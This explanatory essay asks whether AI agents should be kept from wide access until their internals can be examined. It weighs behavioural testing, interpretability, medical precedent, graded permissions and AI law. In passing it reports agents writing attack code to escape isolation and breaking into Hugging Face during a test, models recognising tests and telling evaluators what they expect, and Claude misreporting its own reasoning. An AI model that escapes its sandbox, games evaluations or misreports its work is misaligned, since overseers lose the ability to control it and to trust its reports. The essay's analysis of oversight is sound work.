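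The paper ends with three requests for the industry: to adopt clear levels of autonomy, to build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and to find methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits. Developers could meet the first two, and perhaps the third, without reading any weights.

The break-in fits this warning well, since the agents wrote attack code to get past their isolation. But the scale measures how freely a system acts, not how much damage it can do. A router that chooses whether to open or close a floodgate is only at the second level, while a fully autonomous agent on a computer with no connections can ruin little except that computer's files. The definition is also unclear about coding agents that write and run programs inside an isolated test environment. They match the description in the table, but they stay within preset limits unless they escape.

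Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people involved in such decisions, but a weaker reason to insist on readable internals, because the faulty chip that caused it was in equipment that engineers had designed and could inspect.

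### Behaviour as evidence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distrusts behavioural tests because a model that deceives people would also behave well when they test it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell us something, he writes, but the method is clearly unreliable.

Others have raised the same concern more recently. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that models could learn to give the answers evaluators expect, in an article described in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its safety methods hold up. He wrote in September that auditing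 models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

Observing a system's behaviour can't rule out serious harm, but a rule requiring that certainty would also exclude human staff. It is more useful to ask when good behaviour is enough to justify trust.

In their 2021 article *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability includes how thoroughly developers have checked the software, whether its results hold up when conditions change, its record of successes and failures, and what experts know about the field. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A doctor might have good reason to trust a prediction about a patient's survival and still have to ask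 what the patient wants.

Relying on a system's record works well for a program that has read a million X-rays from the kind of scanner a hospital uses. A new agent has a short record, and part of it may come from tests the agent recognised as tests. A company that applied Durán and Jongsma's criteria strictly would often have to delay giving an agent wide access until the agent had a longer record, but it would not have to wait for an explanation of the weights.

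### Medicines that nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the history of medicine to argue against making explanation a condition of use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors often rely on treatments whose mechanisms they don't know. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

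London also warned that a plausible mechanism can mislead. Doctors have harmed patients with treatments that made sense in theory but failed in trials. He argued that it's a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one when knowledge of causes is incomplete. He wanted regulators to check accuracy carefully and restrict each system to its tested uses.

Drug research may be moving further in this direction. Albergotti (2026) writes in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, a column for Semafor, that some drugs about to reach the market came from analysing huge datasets instead of from a hypothesis about the disease. Drugs found this way still need trials to show that they are safe.

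Thalidomide shows what can go wrong. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Nobody had properly tested its effects on unborn children, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The drug had seemed very safe in adults, much as the taxi model seemed excellent until it was tested on detours.

Yet regulators began to demand much better trials rather than wait for a mechanism. In 1998, the American regulator approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with compulsory pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant and a register of doctors and pharmacies. Researchers didn't identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. For those 12 years, Americans could take the drug because the rules dealt with its known danger, even though nobody could say exactly how it caused harm.

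Unlike a drug, a language model can pursue a goal, and it can behave differently because it has recognised a test. A drug's formula stays the same for decades, while developers replace their models within months. A drug also mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part.

The comparison is therefore strongest for narrow systems that advise a person, which are what London had in mind. To extend it to agents, companies would have to treat them more like new drugs than they usually do. Researchers typically give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds and thousands of patients, stopping if something goes wrong. The history of medicine supports gradual access better than immediate access.

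### People are opaque too

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, also from 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard. Nobody can read the workings of a judge's brain, so other people decide whether the reasons the judge gives are good enough. Zerilli and colleagues thought we should expect similar reasons from a machine, not a detailed account of its inner workings that no human could give.

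The reasons people give for their choices are often unreliable too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Claude did much the same when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, although it had added them in another way.

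This is a good reply to the claim that opacity alone makes a system unfit for responsibility. It's less convincing as a reason to trust a particular model as much as a particular person, because people resemble one another, can be punished, and can't be copied.

The resemblance lets an employer learn a lot from a short interview and an examiner license a driver after a short test. An employer can assume applicants know they must not delete the customer database, but would have to establish this separately for a model.

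Punishment works partly because people know about it in advance. A bookkeeper who thinks of stealing has to weigh the money against prison. A model has no such stake, but the company that made or used it does, so the law could make that company pay for the damage. Whether this makes the company careful depends on whether the law can be enforced. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how a prisoner could spend extra years in jail because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the scoring system suffers nothing. Victims also have to know whom to blame, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI had found that its own agents were involved.

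The most important difference between a model and a human bookkeeper may be that the model can be copied. Its copies share its faults and can all fail on the same day, while dishonest bookkeepers are scattered among different firms. One repair can also fix all the copies, but only after somebody notices the fault.

It is also defensible to hold machines to a stricter standard than people, because researchers can experiment on a network in ways that nobody could on a judge. If society can check machines more thoroughly at a reasonable cost, it may as well do so. Zerilli and colleagues' argument still applies to demands that nobody can meet, which currently include a complete explanation of a large model.

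### What examination could add

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather choose a readable model in the first place than try to explain an opaque one. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that has only three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

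- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The three rules and COMPAS were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see at once that the three rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

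Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods would be. She had worked on medicine, criminal justice, finance and New York's electricity grid without finding a high-stakes task that needed a black box.

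COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. Her examples mostly involve data tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Nobody has a readable model that can write software or answer letters as well as a large language model, so her rule would allow language models to do that work. The rule would prevent a company from using a language model for a high-stakes job if a model made of three simple rules could do it just as well.

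For systems that have no readable equivalent, Amodei hopes for a test, similar to a medical scan, that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, seek power or fail in other ways. Developers would run it before and after trying to fix a problem. He describes detection as a matter of degree, with each advance making more faults detectable.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post written in a personal capacity, he agrees that behaviour is weak evidence but says that people who rely on interpretability often forget to scrutinise it as closely. The results of current tools contain errors, and it's much easier to find a suspicious circuit than to show that there isn't one, so an investigator who has found nothing may have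 missed it.

One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the unexplained remainder, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that explanations so far had captured more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they dealt with. In parameter decomposition, too, the pieces counted as necessary left out much of a small model's later improvement.

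Nanda's alternative is to combine imperfect methods. Some don't require examining a model's internals, such as asking many copies the same question and comparing their answers, or editing a model's reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't in a test. Suppose a company has three checks that each catch 90% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. That would match the 99.9% that Nanda tentatively suggests as a meaning of "highly reliable". But if one dangerous action in 20 is of a kind that all three checks miss, at least 5% will get through, and a fourth check with the same weakness won't catch those.

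Examining internals could be useful even if it never becomes very reliable, because a model may learn to produce harmless-looking text without learning to disguise its activations. A check on activations could then catch what a check on text misses. Probes are simple classifiers that read activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because they work.

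Examination can therefore reduce the chance of serious harm, but nobody can currently show that it would rule such harm out. Anyone who wants to delay access until models are examined has to say how good the examination must be. Companies can begin now if it only has to help, but if it has to prove that a model will never do something terrible, Nanda's view implies that the wait might never end.

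### What waiting would cost

In 2025, Amodei bet that a reliable scan of a model's internals would be possible within five to ten years. But he feared that extremely powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

Even so, Amodei didn't ask governments to make companies perform a scan, let alone wait for one, because he thought the methods were too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies should do. Instead he wanted more research, a duty to disclose safety practices (including any use of interpretability), and controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If democracies had a lead of a year or two, he argued, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Amodei runs a company that would lose a lot of business if it had to wait,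 but his objection to mandatory scans is reasonable, since inspectors can't enforce a test that nobody knows how to perform.

Anthropic has since moved somewhat closer to asking for a delay. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in June 2026 the company called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, goes further. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he wants companies, governments and the laboratories' own employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. Both positions concern building new models, and neither would by itself disconnect the opaque models that companies already use.

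Waiting also hurts people, although they are harder to identify. Waymo's cars rely on neural networks that nobody can fully explain. By the company's own comparison, they have had far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If cities had kept the cars off the road until someone could explain the networks, people would have driven many of those miles themselves, and some would have been badly hurt.

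We can set out the choice with three quantities. Let B be the yearly benefit of giving a system access, L the harm we should expect it to do in a year on average, and d the share of that harm that a future examination would prevent. Waiting for the examination makes sense only if

(1 − d)L < B < L

Suppose the benefit is £10 million a year and an examination would prevent half the harm. If the expected harm is £8 million, the company should connect the system now and examine it when it can. If the expected harm is £15 million, the company should wait, because the examination would bring it down to £7.5 million. If the expected harm is £30 million, the examination would still leave £15 million, so the system should stay disconnected until a better method exists.

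Better examination methods increase d, which widens the range in which waiting is worthwhile. A cheap limit on what the system can do would reduce L immediately and might remove the need to wait. But nobody can measure L well when most of it comes from rare disasters. The benefit and the harm can also fall on different people, and a company that keeps the £10 million while others bear most of the losses has a good reason to call the risk small.

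### Access in proportion to the stakes

Whether access should wait depends heavily on what the system can do, so it makes sense to decide about each connection separately. For example, a water company might want to use the same language model for two jobs.

The first job is to search maintenance records. The model can read them but not change them, and it has no internet connection. Staff ask it 200 questions a day and save five minutes on each, or nearly 17 hours in total. One answer in 200 is wrong and wastes an hour, which leaves a gain of about 16 hours a day. The company has little reason to wait for anyone to explain the weights, since it can stop using the tool whenever it likes. An engineer should still open the original record before closing a valve on the model's advice.

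The second job is to control the pump that fills the town's water tank. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is half full. The town uses 50 cubic metres an hour, and the pump delivers 100. The tank will run dry after ten hours with the pump off, or overflow after ten hours with it on. Suppose the model sends a command every five minutes and one in 200 is wrong. A single mistake hardly matters, because the next command will probably correct it. A fault that makes the model repeat the same mistake all night could leave the town without water, even if its average error rate is still one in 200.

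Two float switches would remove most of this risk. One cuts the pump's power when the tank reaches 900 cubic metres, and the other starts the pump when the level falls to 200, regardless of the model's command. If the pump fails to start, the town still has four hours' supply while someone drives out to repair it. With these switches, a bad model can still waste electricity and wear out the pump, but it can't easily empty the tank.

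The company should then ask, as Rudin does, whether a readable program would do as well. Electricity is often cheaper at night, so a simple program could fill the tank then and otherwise run the pump only when the level is low. Suppose electricity for the pump costs £100,000 a year, the simple program saves 15% of that and the language model saves 17%. Rudin's rule would permit the model, because it performs slightly better. But saving an extra £2,000 a year is a poor reason to put a system that nobody can explain in charge of the water supply.

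This case is easy because the tank gives people hours to react. An insulin pump may need correcting much sooner, and an overdose can kill. Two devices with the same name may therefore warrant different levels of access, depending on how bad the outcome could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether there would be time to do so.

The case for waiting is strongest when the harm is severe, immediate and irreversible, and no simple device can recognise it. Weapons are the obvious example, because no device as simple as a float switch can tell whether the person in front of a weapon is a soldier or a child. Wiblin writes that we can't tell which models, if any, to trust to operate military equipment autonomously. For decisions like these, a good average record isn't enough, and even people who favour wide access elsewhere could reasonably want to wait.

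A weakness of graded access is that permissions tend to expand. After a search tool has worked well for a year, someone may be tempted to let it correct the records too, and then to order spare parts. Each step may look small, but permissions can be more dangerous together than separately. Horvitz and West think people may gradually lose interest in questioning AI systems as these systems become part of everyday life. TechRadar reports that they think partial understanding can be useful if it lets people catch risks early, and they don't ask for a complete explanation of every weight. They also want systems that help build other AI systems to provide explanations people can examine. A company could follow the same idea by treating each new permission as a separate decision that needs its own evidence.

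### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act also sets requirements according to risk. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The model that controls the water company's pump would be in this class if the company used it as a safety component, but the search tool probably would not.

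Three articles come closest to the question of opacity:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. They must receive instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.
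- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and security, including protection against attacks such as poisoned training data.

None of these rules requires anyone to know the mechanism. The Act does require developers to provide technical documents describing a system's general logic and main design choices, but a developer can describe how it built and trained a network without being able to explain what the weights do. A company could comply by testing thoroughly, providing accurate instructions and including a stop button that works. The button would be useful for a pump with a ten-hour reserve, but much less useful for agents that act every few seconds.

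These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Rudin notes that the law is usually understood to require an explanation, not a readable model. She adds that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete, or true to what the model computed. A company might therefore satisfy the law with a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

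Rules about particular decisions can be stricter in practice. Amodei cites mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, and says this prevents them from using some opaque models. Such a rule comes close to withholding access until a model's internals can be examined. But it only requires reasons for individual decisions, so a lender could comply by using a simple scoring system, without any progress on reading neural networks.

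American proposals for the most advanced models rely mainly on disclosure and audits. Transformer reports that SB 315, a law recently passed in Illinois, has auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A draft federal bill published in June 2026 would also have them judge whether the plan adequately addresses catastrophic risks. The draft didn't require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations, although a congressional aide said the final bill would. Transformer doubted that Congress would pass it. As Transformer describes them, neither measure makes a developer explain how its model works. An auditor with the power to demand changes could still require a developer to delay a particular kind of access, which a law requiring only disclosure wouldn't allow.
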